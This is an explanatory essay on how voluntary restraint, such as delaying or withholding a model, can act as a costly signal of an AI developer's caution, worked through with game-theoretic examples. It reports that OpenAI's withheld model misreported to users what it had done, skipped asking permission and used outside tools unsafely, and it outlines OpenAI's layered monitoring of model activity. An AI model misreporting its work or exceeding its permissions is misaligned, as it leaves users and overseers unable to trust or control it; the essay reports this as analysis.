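# Voluntary restraint as a costly signal of an AI developer's caution

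## What restraint is supposed to reveal

In AI development, voluntary restraint is a developer's visible choice to give up speed or revenue for safety when no law requires it. A company may pause a training run, hold back a finished model or move staff from products to safety research. Each of these steps can lower risk directly, and each can also show outsiders how much the company is willing to lose to avoid doing harm. Economists call an action that informs an audience a signal. Signaling theory covers when an observer can learn something from such an action. It began with the study of job markets, was later applied to international crises and reached AI policy in the 2020s.

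A typical case is OpenAI's announcement on September 28, 2026, that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had been aiming for an October release and that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing hard tasks without help. In internal tests, though, it did worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had and had not done, and at asking permission before proceeding. It sometimes used outside tools even where that might be unsafe. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) added that OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models the week before, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

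Outsiders trying to judge how careful OpenAI is have to interpret this, and even the size of the sacrifice is unclear. Beaumont described a delay, while Zeff described a cancelled release, after which the company would work on the safety of later, more capable models. Cancelling the release may have been a small sacrifice if the next model was nearly ready, but a large one if it was far off.

Commentators have read such acts in opposite ways. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) found it encouraging that some of the people building AI had "started acting like it might be dangerous", citing, among other examples, Anthropic's decision not to release its Claude Mythos Preview model broadly. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post on OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6, raised the worry that calling a product too dangerous for the public is also an effective way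 to advertise it. The experts in BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026), a Russian business report on the September training pause, doubted that OpenAI would cede time to its competitors and suspected that publicity played a part.

The circumstances of a delay can also raise doubts about what it reveals. OpenAI postponed a model in July 2025 on the same day that Kimi K2, a strong and cheaper Chinese model, came out. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer*, some people online guessed that OpenAI feared the comparison, though nothing from the company confirmed it. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that GPT-5.6 came out weeks late because the US government had raised concerns about cybersecurity, so that delay was not clearly voluntary.

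### Why outsiders cannot see caution

Three pieces of internal company information would settle how cautious a developer is: the test results, the staff's estimate of the risk, and how much revenue the leadership would forgo. OpenAI published a little about its test results. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said that OpenAI had not publicly defined the standards the model had failed, and that outsiders needed some way to determine how the company makes such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also approved, but noted that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

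A company's claim to be careful does little to set it apart, because a careless company would say the same thing, knowing that nearly everyone it deals with prefers a careful developer. As Quek (2020) explains in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a person cannot credibly convey private information when others know that she has an incentive to bluff. Statements that can be made and broken without penalty are called cheap talk. They can still be informative. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's founding result that such messages can be more precise when the interests of speaker and listener are closer. A safety engineer can therefore convey much more by warning a colleague on the same project than a developer can by talking to a regulator that might restrict it.

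Opening the files would help only up to a point. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that disclosing the information needed to show that a developer is no danger to others may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. He cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a reminder that outsiders struggle to check even cars. Files also can't show how much money the leadership is willing to lose, and the executives themselves may not know until a rival is about to overtake them.

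### Spence's model of education

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can convey information that words cannot. He imagined an employer who cannot tell productive applicants from less productive ones. Later writers call this hidden trait the applicant's type. The employer can see how much education each applicant has acquired. To isolate education's role as a signal, Spence assumed that it does not make anyone more productive. It only costs applicants money, time or effort, and it costs productive applicants less.

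In Spence's example, half the applicants are worth 1 to the employer and half are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units is more productive, and pays those people 2 and everyone else 1. A more productive applicant who gets 1.5 units spends 0.75 and keeps 1.25, which beats the 1 she would earn without the education. A less productive applicant would spend 1.5 and keep 0.5, so he is better off without it. Only the more productive applicants get the education, so the employer's belief proves correct.

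This outcome is stable, or an equilibrium, because nobody gains by acting differently, given what the employer believes, and the employer's beliefs match what people do. It is called a separating equilibrium because the two types act differently, so each person's action reveals their type.

The same costs can also produce a different result. Suppose the employer assumes that an applicant without education is average and pays 1.5, while still offering 2 to anyone with 1.5 units. The productive applicant now keeps 1.25 if she studies and 1.5 if she does not, so nobody studies. The average applicant is in fact worth 1.5, so the employer has no reason to revise anything. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which all types act alike and the employer learns nothing. Pooling can also happen when everyone studies. If the employer assumes that anyone with less than 0.4 units is unproductive and pays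 everyone else the average wage, both types will get 0.4 units of education. Spence called such requirements "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information".

Partly separating equilibria lie between these cases. Some careless types copy the careful ones and some do not, so the action makes it more likely, but not certain, that a developer is careful. Spence noted that random differences in the cost of education would make the signal in his own example similarly imperfect.

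When the model is applied to AI, the developer replaces the applicant, and the developer's type is how much it will give up to reduce risk. The simplest version has two types, the careful developer and the careless one, who gives risk less weight but need not intend harm. Restraint replaces education, and rivals, officials, job seekers, customers and investors replace the employer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August 2026 all the frontier AI companies had adopted the word "pacing" and signed a joint letter under that heading. The letter may have helped the companies coordinate, but the word cannot help anyone tell them apart because they all use it.

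In Spence's model, the sender need not think of herself as signaling; she only needs to respond to costs and benefits. A difference in cost is necessary for the signal to separate more productive workers from less productive ones, but it is not sufficient. If education came only in lumps of one unit or three, one unit would be too little to distinguish the productive workers, and three would cost them more than they gained. And if education were very productive relative to its cost, everyone would invest heavily and it might stop working as a signal. The same concern applies to withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Baronchelli compared releasing it to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but a carmaker that cared about safety only because of its legal bills would hold that car back too. If a model misreports its own actions badly enough to drive customers away, withholding it is good business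 for cautious and incautious developers alike.

Spence's model fits AI developers less well in other respects. His employer hires many applicants and later sees how each performs, so experience corrects mistaken beliefs. Observers of AI companies have only a few developers and a short record to learn from. As late as August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's slowdown might be the first by a frontier developer over cyber concerns. With so little evidence, mistaken beliefs about what a careful developer does could last a long time. Spence also confined his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. AI developers face the same audiences repeatedly, which may give some weight even to statements that require no sacrifice, provided that somebody eventually finds out whether they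 were true.

### Two sources of caution

A developer can hold back because it thinks the danger is greater, or because it cares more about a danger of a given size. The discussion so far has treated both as a single quantity, caution. Suppose one developer puts the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 100, while another, with a similar model, puts it at 1 in 500 but minds the accident five times as much. Both would accept the same delay to prevent it, so an observer who sees only the delay cannot tell which developer is which.

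A delay based on a high estimate of risk may end as soon as a test is reassuring, and the estimate may give other companies with similar models new information. A delay based on greater concern is better evidence of how the same company will treat its next model, but it gives competitors little information about their own. The estimate may also be high because the company's model is worse than others. Zeff's account of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had regressed from its predecessor, fits that explanation at least as well as it fits unusual conscientiousness.

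Inaction is ambiguous in the same way. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Anthropic did not follow. According to Axios, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevent the misbehavior that might call for such a pause. Anthropic may have faced less danger, as it claimed, but its statement cannot rule out that it was less willing to stop. Spence similarly observed in his notes that education might signal things other than ability to work, such as status, and that its cost might track one kind of ability and not another.

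### How the idea reached AI policy

Political scientists took up costly signals because governments in a crisis face the same credibility problem. A state that would fight wants its adversary to know it, but a state that would not fight makes the same threats. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes leaders who expose themselves to punishment at home if they back down from leaders who spend resources at the outset, such as by mobilizing troops. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either type of signal, though he conceded that this logic does not seem to hold in every real case. Quek later extended Fearon's two kinds of cost to four. Fearon's leaders want to show that they will bear the costs of a fight, while an AI developer that holds back wants to show roughly the opposite, that it will bear the costs of staying out of a race.

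*Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applied the idea of costly signals to AI in October 2023. It was published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its main readers were policymakers worried about miscalculation between states, and two of its three case studies concern military AI and the American government's promotion of "democratic AI". The third covers private companies and the release of language models, including Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022. The brief defines costly signals as statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if it fails to make good on them. This is a little looser than Spence's condition, because a penalty that careful and careless developers would risk equally readily does not distinguish them, however large it is. CSET's *Summary of Decoding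 Intentions* cautions that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments.

Sarita Rosenstock, a philosopher at the University of Melbourne, had approached the subject a few months earlier through the evolutionary study of communication. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), she uses "beneficence signaling" for any way developers can express that their technology and process are good for society, including press releases, ethics principles and agreeing to an independent audit. But developers cannot choose which of their visible actions others will treat as evidence. A signal means whatever it reliably accompanies in practice, which may have little to do with what its sender intended. A company's ethics principles can therefore be useless for predicting what it will do, even if the people who drafted them were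 entirely sincere.

Rosenstock proposes that outsiders look for signals that are hard to fake, since she does not think they can detect intentions at all. In her examples from biology, a gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows an agility that a slow gazelle could not imitate, but harmless frogs do copy the bright colors of poisonous ones. Where imitation is possible, a cost can make a signal hard to fake, as long as honest senders can bear that cost. This condition is a serious limit in a competitive industry, because low-cost signals require no change in behavior and costly ones may be incompatible with staying in business.

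She also expects signals to become less reliable, because once people reward an indicator, companies will pursue the indicator itself. In her account, deception can still last as long as it stays rare or developers know much more than their audiences, and she expects AI to widen that gap. The paper is a conceptual framework and does not test these claims against what developers have done. Its most useful correction to the simple model is probably its attention to audiences, since the same action can carry different information to different people.

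### The audiences and their decisions

Rival developers have to decide whether to slow down as well, carry on, or use the opening to get ahead. Brundage stresses that they have an interest in good evidence, because a company that knows its competitors are taking precautions has less reason to cut corners to keep up. Regulators have to decide whether they can rely on voluntary measures or need binding rules, and which companies to inspect most closely. Barez and another of the Science Media Centre's experts, Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield, welcomed OpenAI's decision but apparently thought voluntary measures were not enough. Barez called for independent oversight and Newman-Griffis for enforceable regulation.

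Some recruits will accept less pay or prestige to work at a company whose caution they believe in. Customers decide whether to give a model access to their files and accounts. Investors decide whether to supply money and on what terms, and they may take a delay as evidence of sound management or of a product that does not work. All of these people read the same announcement on September 28. If a developer discloses how much revenue it has given up in order to reassure a regulator, its investors see that figure too.

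## When a delay separates careful developers from careless ones

In the simplest case, the only audience is a regulator watching two AI developers, one careful and one careless, without knowing which is which. Each has a finished model that it could release today. Every week of delay costs the careful developer k_C and the careless one k_R (R for "reckless"). A developer that the regulator judges to be careful gets fewer inspections and quicker approvals, which are worth B_C to the careful developer and B_R to the careless one.

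Suppose the regulator assumes that a developer who waits at least d weeks is careful and one who releases sooner is careless. Any delay costs money, but waiting longer than d weeks earns no more trust, and a shorter delay earns none. Each developer therefore either waits exactly d weeks or doesn't wait at all.

The rule works only if the careless developer decides not to wait. Copying the careful one would gain it B_R and cost it k_R for each of the d weeks, so it releases at once if

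k_R d ≥ B_R.

The careful developer has to find the delay worthwhile, which it does if

k_C d ≤ B_C.

Dividing each condition by the weekly cost gives a range of delays that work:

B_R/k_R ≤ d ≤ B_C/k_C.

The careless developer would accept a delay of at most B_R/k_R in exchange for the regulator's trust, and the careful developer would accept at most B_C/k_C. A delay can separate the two only if the careful developer's limit is at least as long as the careless one's (B_R/k_R ≤ B_C/k_C).

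*On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) gives the same two conditions for a job market in which workers either send one high signal or do not. The wage gap must be at least what the signal costs the more able worker and at most what it costs the less able one. A pooling equilibrium remains possible under the same conditions. A regulator that treats all developers identically, whatever they do, creates no such gap. B_C and B_R are then zero, and neither developer has any reason to wait in the hope of better treatment from the regulator.

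### A worked example

In this example, each week of delay costs the careful developer $4 million and the careless one $10 million, and the regulator's trust is worth $60 million to each. The careless developer will wait up to 60/10 = 6 weeks for that trust, and the careful one up to 60/4 = 15 weeks, so any delay from 6 to 15 weeks separates them. The table shows each developer's net gain or loss from waiting, in millions of dollars, if waiting earns the regulator's trust. The last column changes one number, which the next paragraph explains.

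| Delay | Careful developer | Careless developer, trust worth 60 | Careless developer, trust worth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | +48 | +30 | +170 |
| 6 weeks | +36 | 0 | +140 |
| 10 weeks | +20 | −40 | +100 |
| 15 weeks | 0 | −90 | +50 |
| 20 weeks | −20 | −140 | 0 |

Now suppose that trust is worth $200 million to the careless developer. This is plausible if inspectors would make it redo much of its work but would find little to change at the careful developer. The careless developer will now copy any delay shorter than 20 weeks, and the careful one still won't wait more than 15. No delay separates them, even though each week costs the careless developer two and a half times as much. At these weekly costs, a delay can separate them only if the careless developer values trust at no more than two and a half times what the careful one does, or $150 million.

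Economists express this comparison as the single-crossing condition, which requires that the careful type always need less in return for extra restraint. Kreps and Sobel (1994) illustrate it with used cars in *Signalling*, a survey of the theory. The owners of a good car and a bad car can each offer a warranty, which costs the seller more the longer it lasts. If the owner of the bad car would accept a longer warranty in return for some increase in price, the owner of the good car must strictly prefer that trade. On a graph of warranty length against price, a curve joining the deals that one owner finds equally attractive then crosses the other owner's curve only once.

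Developers accept delay in exchange for trust, which can be measured by the probability the regulator assigns to a developer's being careful. In the first version of the example, the careful developer's loss from a week of delay is 4/60 of the value of full trust, or about 7 percent, and the careless developer's is 10/60, or about 17 percent. The careful developer therefore needs a smaller rise in trust to accept another week. In the second version, the careless developer's figure falls to 10/200, or 5 percent, so it is now more willing to wait than the careful one. Comparing only their weekly losses would miss this reversal.

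Kreps and Sobel show that when the single-crossing condition holds, a higher type never sends a lower signal in equilibrium than a lower type. A longer delay therefore cannot be evidence of less caution in the first version, or of more caution in the second.

### The shortest delay that works

The careful developer would prefer to delay only 6 weeks, which costs it $24 million and leaves it $36 million better off. If a regulator required 14 weeks, the delay would separate the two developers equally well, but the careful one would pay $56 million for the same trust. Spence found the same in his model, where infinitely many education requirements separate the workers. Raising the requirement within that range hurts the productive workers without improving the sorting.

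The intuitive criterion is one argument for expecting the shortest delay. According to Kreps and Sobel, the economist Sanford Grossman introduced it informally in 1981, and Kreps and In-Koo Cho codified it in 1987. Suppose everyone expects a careful developer to delay for 10 weeks, and one developer announces 7. A 7-week delay would cost a careless developer $70 million, more than it could gain even if the regulator were fully convinced it was careful. The regulator should therefore infer that the developer is careful. A careful developer that trusts the regulator to reason this way will switch to 7 weeks, and the same reasoning applies to any expected delay longer than 6. Kreps and Sobel also report a common criticism, that the argument depends on treating each party's payoff in the current equilibrium as guaranteed, yet it is meant to show that the equilibrium will not last.

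The result is the least-cost separating delay, also called the Riley outcome after the economist John Riley. As *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) puts the general rule, the signal has to cost the low type at least as much as it would gain by imitation, and the least-cost signal costs it exactly that much. In the developers' case the delay is B_R/k_R weeks and costs the careful developer

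k_C × B_R/k_R,

which is 4 × 60/10 = 24. The careful developer's own benefit from trust does not appear in this expression. The price it pays depends on how badly the careless developer wants to be trusted and on the ratio of their weekly costs.

The careful developer has to spend more if imitation gets cheaper for the careless one. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* describes a range in which the low type uses AI help to produce its signal while the high type, who would save less, still works by hand. Such help changes the cost of imitation and can support pooling. A careless AI developer might similarly spend the weeks of a delay training its next model on the idle chips. If that cuts its weekly cost from 10 to 5, it will be willing to delay for up to 12 weeks, and the careful developer has to spend 48 to outlast it. If both developers recover half their costs this way, the delay needed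 to separate them also doubles to 12 weeks, but the careful developer still pays only 24.

The calculation also assumes that the regulator knows the careless developer's weekly cost. If the regulator knew only that this cost was between 5 and 10, it would have to ask for a 12-week delay to be safe, which would cost a careful developer 48.

Real developers also come in more than two degrees of caution. Add a middling developer that loses 6 a week by waiting, and let the regulator's trust be worth 30 to any developer it takes for middling and 60 to any it takes for careful. The middling developer has to wait 3 weeks to set itself apart from the careless one, so it loses 18 and keeps 12. The careful developer now needs a delay long enough that the middling one would not copy it. Copying would bring the middling developer 60, minus 6 for each week of delay, so the delay has to last 8 weeks to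 bring this down to the 12 it already has. The careful developer now loses 32 by waiting, up from 24, entirely because it must also set itself apart from a developer nearly as careful as itself.

### Where the weekly cost comes from

Careful and careless developers both lose sales while a model sits unreleased, so lost sales alone don't explain why a week's delay should cost the careful one less. The difference has to come from what each thinks it gets in return.

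Suppose each developer forgoes $12 million in profit for every week it waits, and spends the week on testing that lowers the chance of a serious accident by 1 in 1,000. An accident would cost the developer $2 billion in lawsuits and lost customers and do $6 billion of harm to other people, so a week of testing saves the developer $2 million and prevents $6 million of harm to others on average. A developer that ignores the harm to others puts the net cost of a week at $10 million (12 − 2), while one that counts it in full puts it at $4 million (12 − 2 − 6). These are the weekly costs in the example above.

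Developers may also differ in how much they themselves expect to lose from an accident. One that has built its business on a reputation for safety could lose more customers, which would lower its weekly cost of waiting even if it cared nothing for strangers. But a company cannot lose more than it has. Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock market listing that the insurance industry as a whole may not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Harm on that scale would fall mostly on people outside the company, so only a developer that cares about them would take it into account.

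A developer with a high estimate of AI risk may still have a lot to lose by waiting. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. The example depends instead on how much one company's extra week of waiting lowers the danger. If competitors would release something equally dangerous in that week, the reduction could be close to zero, and a frightened developer would then lose nearly as much from each week of waiting as an indifferent one.

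The careful developer's weekly cost can even be higher than the careless one's. Suppose the careful developer has only a small lead, so that a competitor would permanently take some of its customers, and it forgoes $20 million a week where the careless one forgoes $12 million. Its weekly cost is then 20 − 2 − 6 = $12 million. It will wait at most 5 weeks for trust worth $60 million, while the careless developer will wait up to 6. The careful developer cares about risk as much as before, but it can't show this by delaying. Investors who want a return by a certain date have the same effect because they make each lost week more expensive.

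*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind leads players to develop less safely, which gives some support to the idea that a developer's position in the race matters. It also analyzes a game in which two identical players must each be always safe or always unsafe, and an unsafe player risks losing everything. Mutual safety is stable only if the maximum risk is at least about 52 percent, and mutual recklessness is stable up to about 92 percent. Between those figures, the same two players could settle into either pattern, so it would be a mistake to infer from safe play that they were careful by nature. The game is highly stylized and the percentages depend on its payoffs, so they don't show where the AI industry stands.

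If the danger is great enough, a careless developer will wait for purely selfish reasons, like the carmaker with the faulty brakes. If its own loss from an accident rose to $12 billion, a week of testing would save it $12 million in expected losses, as much as it forgoes in profit, so waiting would cost it nothing overall. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) derives a related result for two firms that can either race or go slower. If the risk of disaster is small relative to the gain from speed, they cannot sustain the slower pace at all. At intermediate levels of risk, they can sustain it only if each would find out soon enough that the other had sped up. At high levels, they can sustain it however long detection takes, although racing always remains a possible outcome too. A joint slowdown could therefore reflect a shared estimate of the danger and have little to do with either firm's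 concern for others.

### Rich and poor developers

A careless developer gains by copying a delay only if the regulator's trust is worth more to it than the delay costs, however much cash it has. If the trust is worth $60 million and the delay costs $100 million, even a rich developer loses $40 million by copying. Size alone doesn't change how long a developer will wait. A company three times as large may gain three times as much from the trust ($180 million) but also lose three times as much each week ($30 million), so it will still wait 180/30 = 6 weeks. Size helps an imitator when trust brings better treatment across its whole business but the delay holds up only one product, which could be true of a company that earns most of its money from search or social media.

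Lack of cash is a more direct problem for the careful developer. The developer puts its net cost at $4 million a week because it counts $8 million of avoided risk as a gain, but that gain brings in no cash. A 6-week delay still costs it 6 × 12 = $72 million in cash. If it has reserves of $60 million and no lender, it has to stop after 5 weeks, though it would have been willing to wait three times as long. The careless developer then matches the 5-week delay, because doing so has a net cost of $50 million and earns it trust worth $60 million.

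Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Delaying one model would cost only part of that, since customers would keep paying for the older ones. Mowshowitz also puts the company's cash at $131 billion, roughly a hundred weeks of revenue, and its commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion. Those commitments do not directly raise the cost of a delay, because Anthropic presumably owes the money whether or not it releases a model, but they make lost revenue harder to replace.

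Anthropic could therefore bear some unilateral delay, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as ruling out "pacing" unless the rest of the industry joins in. Anthropic also argues there that it will lose to its rivals unless its models come to improve themselves. On that account, it would lose a great deal with each week it waited. A careful developer that believed this would refuse to slow down alone, and so would a careless one, so the refusal doesn't show which kind Anthropic is. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much the company would give up for safety. If he is right, Anthropic may be more careful than investors would conclude from reading it.

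### When the careless gain most from trust

A problem similar to the version of the example in which trust is worth $200 million to the careless developer arises in international relations. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries if it were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, meaning the ability to get its way in every domain indefinitely. An adversary that feared for its survival might attack first. One way the United States could try to show that it would leave other countries alone is to incur a sunk cost, which it would bear immediately and not recover, whatever happened later.

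Their model has two players. State A is about to gain the advantage, and it is either restrained or aggressive. It knows its own type, but State B knows only the probability that A is restrained. The game has three stages:

1. State A learns its type and chooses how much to spend on a signal, m, which can be zero.
2. State B sees m and decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does, the game ends.
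3. If there has been no war, A gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it against B.

Each side loses c in a war. If A exploits its advantage, B loses V_B, which is more than c, so B would rather fight than let an aggressive A exploit it. An aggressive A gains V_D by exploiting B, while a restrained A gains nothing. If A leaves B alone, both sides get zero. In every case A also loses the m it spent at the start.

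For the signal to work, a restrained A would have to spend m and avoid a war, while an aggressive A spent nothing and suffered one. Patell and Guest prove that this cannot be an equilibrium. Suppose it were. An aggressive A that spent nothing would end up with −c. If it spent m instead, B would take it for restrained and hold off, and A could then exploit its advantage and end up with V_D − m. There are two cases to consider:

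- If m is less than V_D + c, the aggressive state does better by copying the signal, so the signal no longer identifies the restrained state.
- If m is V_D + c or more, copying no longer pays, but the restrained state now spends more than c to avoid a war that would cost it only c. It would rather not send the signal either.

If c = 60 and V_D = 140, for instance, a restrained state will give up at most 60 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one will give up as much as 200. The aggressive state would therefore give up any amount that the restrained one would.

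Patell and Guest then give the aggressive state an additional motive by supposing that it loses something if it leaves its advantage unused, perhaps because B might catch up. This makes no difference to the result. The aggressive state now has one more reason to exploit its advantage in the third stage, and the same two cases apply. (It does matter for some of the other kinds of cost that they consider, which the next section takes up.)

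The result also follows from the separation conditions above. A dollar spent on the signal costs both types a dollar, so k_C = k_R. Avoiding war is worth c to the restrained state and c + V_D to the aggressive one. Separation would therefore require c + V_D ≤ c, which is impossible if aggression brings any gain. Partial separation is also impossible. If an aggressive state were indifferent between paying and not paying, a restrained state facing the same odds of war would strictly prefer not to pay, because avoiding war is worth less to it. B therefore learns nothing from the spending and keeps its prior beliefs.

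Patell and Guest write about governments and treat the role of companies as a possible objection. They reply that the American government may buy or closely supervise what the companies build, and that adversaries may assume close ties even where none exist. They do not claim that the proof applies to a company trying to impress a regulator, and only some of its assumptions hold in that case.

The assumption that the worse type has more to gain from trust carries over best. A regulator that doesn't trust a developer can impose binding rules on it, and those rules would burden a careless developer more because it has more to change. The pattern may reverse for other audiences. A recruit who wants to work on safety is probably worth more to a developer that will act on her findings than to one that will ignore them, which would make B_C larger than B_R.

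The assumption of equal costs holds for some gestures but not others. A donation to a safety institute costs a careful and a careless developer the same, so the proof applies almost unchanged unless the careful one also values the institute's work. A delay spent on testing is different because the careful developer values preventing accidents. In the example, this let the careful developer stand out as long as trust was worth no more than two and a half times as much to its careless competitor as to itself, a margin that Patell and Guest's restrained state does not have.

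The third assumption is that State A becomes so powerful that no one can punish it for exploiting B. Courts, customers and future regulators can still punish a company that misuses a regulator's trust, so it has less to gain from deception. But if a company expects its next few models to put it permanently ahead, the gain from appearing careful until then could outweigh any weekly cost of waiting, much as V_D does in the model.

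Patell and Guest are also less pessimistic than the proof might suggest. In their model, A is certain to gain its advantage, while a real adversary would doubt whether such an advantage was possible, whether the United States was about to get it and whether it would want to use it. Given those doubts, a small increase in confidence might be enough to prevent an attack. A regulator may be in a similar position, since it often needs only enough evidence to decide which of two companies to inspect first. But the signal must still carry some information, and in their model a sunk cost carries none.

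### What the careful developer pays for recognition

In the original example, the careful developer spends $24 million to prove to the regulator that it is careful. If the regulator could see the developer's type directly, the developer could release its model at once and keep the money. Whether the signal still leaves the developer better off depends on how the regulator would treat developers it could not tell apart.

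Suppose the value of trust rises in proportion to the probability that a developer is careful. If half of all developers are careful and none delays, each gets treatment worth $30 million. A careful developer that separates itself by delaying gains, because it ends up with $60 million − $24 million = $36 million, while a careless one falls from $30 million to zero. If three-quarters of developers are careful, the average treatment is worth $45 million, and a careful developer would be better off if nobody signaled. Careful developers therefore gain from signaling only if they make up less than 60 percent of the total. Spence derived the general rule for his job market: the more productive workers can gain from signaling only if the share of less productive workers exceeds the ratio of the two groups' signaling costs. Here that ratio is 4/10, which gives the same threshold.

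The shortest delay that separates careful developers from careless ones does not depend on the proportion of each. Kreps and Sobel regard this as perhaps the least appealing feature of the theory. If 99 cars in 100 are good, their owners must still offer long warranties to distinguish them from the one bad car, but if all 100 were good, no warranties would be needed. Similarly, a single careless developer can force 99 careful ones to wait 6 weeks each. Some theorists find it more plausible that the careful developers would accept slightly less trust and release at once.

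Unlike burned money, a delay can also make the model safer. Six weeks of waiting cost the careful developer $72 million in profit, but the testing it did in those weeks prevented $48 million in expected harm, including $36 million to other people. The developer therefore paid only the remaining $24 million to be recognized as careful. The safety benefit also makes the signal possible. Burning money costs careful and careless developers the same amount, so it could not separate two developers that each valued trust at $60 million.

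An idle delay is no better a signal than burning money, since it costs both developers the full $12 million a week. Even a delay used for testing may become less useful over time, because testers are likely to find the worst problems first. Suppose that testing is as useful as before for 4 weeks and then finds nothing more. The careless developer has by then lost a net $40 million, and each further week costs it $12 million, so it gives up after about 5 weeks and 5 days. The careful developer pays $16 million for the first 4 weeks and $20 million for the rest, a total of $36 million instead of $24 million. It has to wait slightly less time than before, but the last 12 days don't make the model safer.

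## Pledges, one-off costs, running costs and refundable costs

A developer that delays a model starts losing money at once. Other costs come later, and some never come if the developer keeps its word. Quek sorts costly signals into four kinds by whether the sender bears the cost now or later and whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterwards.

| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Does the amount depend on later conduct? | Example |
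|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Sales lost from a cancelled launch |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A published promise to pause |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Permanent monitoring of its models |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers money if it keeps its word | A deposit held in escrow |

A sunk cost doesn't affect what the developer does next. For example, the sales that OpenAI lost by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra are gone whether or not it rushes out the successor. A promise to pause costs nothing when a developer publishes it, but it gives the developer a reason to pause later if someone would notice and punish a breach.

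Most real actions combine several kinds of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, where the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep an instalment cost. A long delay also combines the two, because the developer has already lost some sales and will lose more in the coming weeks. Quek also distinguishes instalments that the sender cannot escape from those it might stop paying. In the second case, the sender may also have to tie its hands. A developer can end an open-ended delay at any time, so observers should count future losses only to the extent that they believe the delay will continue.

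In December 2017, Quek tested whether people find some kinds of cost more convincing than others. The 1,707 American adults who took part read a story in which one country threatens another with war over territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat. With reducible costs, the average rating rose from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95. With sunk costs, the ratings were 3.42, 2.99 and 4.27, so a small cost did no better than none. Tied hands followed the same pattern as sunk costs. Even the highest instalment cost was not significantly more convincing than no cost.

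The wording may account for part of this. When the cost is zero, all four stories describe the same threat, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Comparisons within each kind of cost are more reliable, and they suggest that a token sacrifice earns little credit unless the sender can recover the cost by keeping its word. People may judge a company differently from an invented country, however.

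### Monitoring as a running cost

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also announced the company's August pause, estimates that monitoring, a running cost, takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text the model produces) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that need more computing power. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages OpenAI's staff, who should stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

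eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described this as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, but OpenAI's estimate covers only the work that it monitors. In August this meant training and tests in which its stronger models use tools, and all tool use by Astra. If such work made up 30 percent of the company's computing, the monitoring would add 6 percent to the total.

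That is still a lot of money, but a careless developer might spend it too. OpenAI extended its monitoring after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Any developer has selfish reasons to stop its models from stealing data or breaking into other companies' systems. Only spending beyond what those reasons would justify is evidence of caution, and outsiders do not know how much they would justify.

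The expense also gives OpenAI no direct incentive to behave well later, since it pays the same amount either way. The monitoring itself might, because it leaves records that an investigator could use. But the company could reduce the coverage without outsiders noticing. If monitoring costs $10 million a month and observers see a one-in-ten chance each month that the company will stop, they should expect it to spend about $100 million in total, even if the company says the system is permanent.

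### Deposits and other refundable costs

Suppose a developer deposits $100 million with an independent third party and forfeits the money if it releases its next model before an outside auditor approves the safety tests. A developer that intends to wait loses only the use of the money in the meantime, while one that intends to release early loses all of it. The deposit therefore signals caution even if customers and voters don't care about broken promises.

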